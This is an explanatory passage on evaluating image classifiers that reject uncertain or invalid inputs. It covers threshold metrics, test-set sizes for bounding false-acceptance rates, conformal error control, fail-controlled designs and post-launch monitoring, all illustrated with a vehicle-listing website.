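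Traub and colleagues objected in 2024 that this area gives too much weight to errors with the highest confidence. Suppose a classifier makes one error on ten images. If the error has the highest confidence of the ten, the error rate is 1 after one accepted image, 1/2 after two, and so on, for an average of 0.293. Moving the error to second place lowers the average by 0.1, but moving it from ninth place to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. Traub and colleagues divide the errors by all ten images instead of only the accepted ones, so each move one place down lowers the average by 0.01. Their measure changed the ranking of methods considerably on five of their six datasets.

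Their correction makes the area easier to interpret because each undetected error counts the same at every coverage. The area still averages over thresholds that the application won't use and ignores the difference between mild and serious errors. In *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) had already written that a cost function is the ideal measure where one exists. They also note that curves are impractical for classifiers with built-in rejection, which may need retraining for every point on the curve.

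They propose three measures for designers without a cost function. One is *classification quality*, the share of all decisions that either keep a right label or reject a wrong one. Suppose half of the valid images each design rejected in the test above would have been mislabelled. If rejecting an invalid image also counts as correct, A's classification quality is 92% and B's is 89%. A scores higher because the measure counts publishing a bogus advertisement as no worse than rejecting a correctly labelled car.

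Spratling uses essentially the same calculation, but applies it to five kinds of test image: ordinary images, images with blur or other damage, images altered to deceive the classifier, unfamiliar objects, and unrecognisable images such as noise. A system in use has only one confidence threshold, so the same threshold has to work for all five. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average AUROC of about 93% on four types of unrecognisable image, but at the chosen threshold it rejected only 62.6% of them.

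The best of the published robust networks in his tests was correct on just over 77% of images, averaged over the five kinds. It was correct on 93.5% of ordinary images but only 48.5% of unrecognisable ones. A CIFAR-100 network that led a ranking for resistance to altered images accepted about 94% of unrecognisable images. Testing on one kind of image would not have revealed such weaknesses, so the benchmark's range of images is more useful to a designer than its average score. The average gives the five kinds equal weight, which probably doesn't match any particular application, and counts all wrong labels equally.

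### How many invalid images a test needs

B accepted 40 of the 1,000 invalid images in the test, so its true false-acceptance rate on such images is probably between about 3% and 5.5%. This estimate is precise enough to choose B over A, but showing that a rate is very low takes far more images.

Suppose a design accepts none of n invalid images. If its true rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the designer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

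(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A test with no false acceptances therefore needs about 3,000 invalid images to show that the false acceptance rate is below 0.1%. If the design accepts one invalid image, the test needs about 4,700. Since only 2% of the website's uploads are invalid, someone would have to sort through about 150,000 uploads to find 3,000 invalid ones.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent and come from the same mixture as future invalid inputs. Three thousand frames from one video of a sofa provide little evidence about other sofas. If a sample contains 2,990 sofas and ten toy cars and the design accepts none of them, the acceptance rate for toy cars could still be as high as 26%. The designer should therefore report the count for each kind of invalid input. The designer should also report a separate count for tests with altered inputs, because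 an attacker looks for images that a random sample misses.

### Controlling errors among accepted labels

Conformal prediction can control how often a set of labels leaves out the true class, but a website that publishes only the sets that contain a single label needs to know how often those labels are wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate this error rate for two classes. The website could use "car" and "truck" as its two classes, so that confusing a sports car with a sedan doesn't count as an error.

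A conformal set can then contain no label, one label or both. The system publishes single labels and rejects the rest, treating an empty set as a sign of novelty and a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity. An empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels is always right. All remaining errors must therefore fall on the single labels:

error rate of single labels = (error rate of all sets − share of empty sets) / share of single labels

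Even if 95% of sets are guaranteed to contain the true class, the error rate of the published labels can be above or below 5%. Suppose 1,000 photographs produce 20 empty sets, 800 single labels and 180 sets with both classes. About 50 sets should miss the true class, including all 20 empty ones, so the estimated error rate of the published labels is (50 − 20)/800, or 3.75%. If there are no empty sets and only 600 single labels, it is 50/600, or 8.3%.

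The designer can make this estimate without labelling the new photographs, and can repeat it with different settings to see which error and rejection rates are possible. Some rates may be unachievable. In one experiment on chemical data, at most about 40% of the sets contained a single label, so the system had to reject at least 60% of inputs.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also correct earlier work that ignored the size of the calibration set. The 5% error rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate with a particular set may be higher. To be 95% sure that the true error rate is at most 5%, the designer has to set the target below 5% by a margin of √(ln 20 / 2h), where h is the number of calibration images. With 10,000 images the margin is 1.2 percentage points. With 1,000 it is 3.9, so the designer has to set the target to 1.1%, which leads to more rejections. With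 500 it is 5.5, which is larger than the 5% it is subtracted from, so this method can't provide the guarantee.

The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration and new images is equally likely. Invalid uploads break this assumption if the calibration set contains only vehicles. Suppose 20 sofas join the first 1,000 photographs and each receives a single label. The estimate barely changes, from 3.75% to 3.8%, but 50 of the 820 published labels are now wrong, or 6.1%. Conformal control can therefore limit confusions between cars and trucks, but the website has to measure false acceptances separately.

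### Comparing fail-controlled designs

Khokhar and colleagues call a classifier *fail-controlled* if it turns most of its wrong answers into rejections that the surrounding system can handle. They describe nine designs and test seven. They leave out a watchdog timer, which rejects predictions that take an unusually long or short time, because its results depend on the hardware. They also leave out classifiers with built-in self-checks, which common software doesn't provide.

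The simplest designs tested check the input, the output probabilities, or both. *Recovery blocks* try several classifiers in turn until one is confident enough. Two other designs let several classifiers vote, one with equal weights and one with unequal weights. *Stacking* trains another classifier to combine their answers. Voting with equal weights left the fewest wrong answers overall.

A design's performance varied greatly with the data. On records of faults in metro trains, an input check reduced a random forest's errors from 12.6% to almost none, and nearly all the predictions it rejected were wrong. On network traffic, the same design reduced errors from 12.3% to 2.6%, but it rejected 22% of predictions, more than half of which were right.

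They also measured how often each design rejected unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the results for five designs in per cent:

| Design | Network attacks | Software errors | Metro faults | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 83 | 82 | 100 | 99 | 83 | 86 |
| Output check | 0 | 4 | 0 | 90 | 32 | 26 |
| Equal voting | 83 | 82 | 100 | 90 | 37 | 25 |
| Weighted voting | 78 | 49 | 98 | 100 | 80 | 86 |
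| Stacking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 22 | 20 |

We can learn little about invalid inputs from these figures. The unfamiliar images were ordinary test photographs with changes such as rotation, noise or different colours, so a picture of a flower still showed a flower. In the first three columns, the classifiers only had to separate normal records from abnormal ones, and "abnormal" is the correct label even for an unknown kind of attack. Stacking never rejected such records, but it had learned that rejections by the other classifiers often indicated an abnormal record, so it may have labelled many of them correctly. For the website, a high figure in this table could be a disadvantage, because a design that rejects most altered flowers might also reject sedans under snow.

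A train can stop if its classifier keeps rejecting inputs, but an aircraft can't simply shut down a component in flight. The final test should therefore include the surrounding system and produce enough rejections in a row to show whether that system can handle them.

### Monitoring after launch

The rejection rate is the easiest figure to monitor once a design is in use. In the test, B rejected 5% of valid images and 96% of invalid ones. With 2% invalid uploads, the website should expect to reject about 6.8% of all uploads. A rise to 10.5% could mean that the share of invalid uploads has tripled to 6%, or that snow or a new phone camera has raised the rejection rate for valid photographs to 8.7%. Sorting a random sample of rejected photographs by hand would show which explanation is right.

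The rejection rate can fail to reveal the most harmful change, a rise in false acceptances. Suppose the share of invalid uploads rises from 2% to 6% because people start uploading a new kind of toy car, and B accepts all of the new toys. The rejection rate falls slightly, to 6.6%, while false acceptances become about 50 times as common. The website therefore also needs to check a random sample of accepted photographs. Of 500 such photographs, about 22 would now be invalid, compared with fewer than one before. Complaints from buyers would help too, but they arrive late, and some bogus advertisements are never reported.

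If the share of invalid uploads has changed, the designer should recalculate the thresholds using the new share and test them on images that weren't used to set them.

If people review the rejected inputs, their workload needs monitoring too. At 10,000 uploads a day and 30 seconds per rejection, reviewing takes 5.7 hours a day if 6.8% of uploads are rejected and 8.7 hours, more than one person's working day, if 10.5% are. Reviewers who fall behind may start approving photographs after a glance, so the website should track the queue length and the time spent on each image. Mixing in some photographs with known answers would show how often reviewers accept invalid ones.
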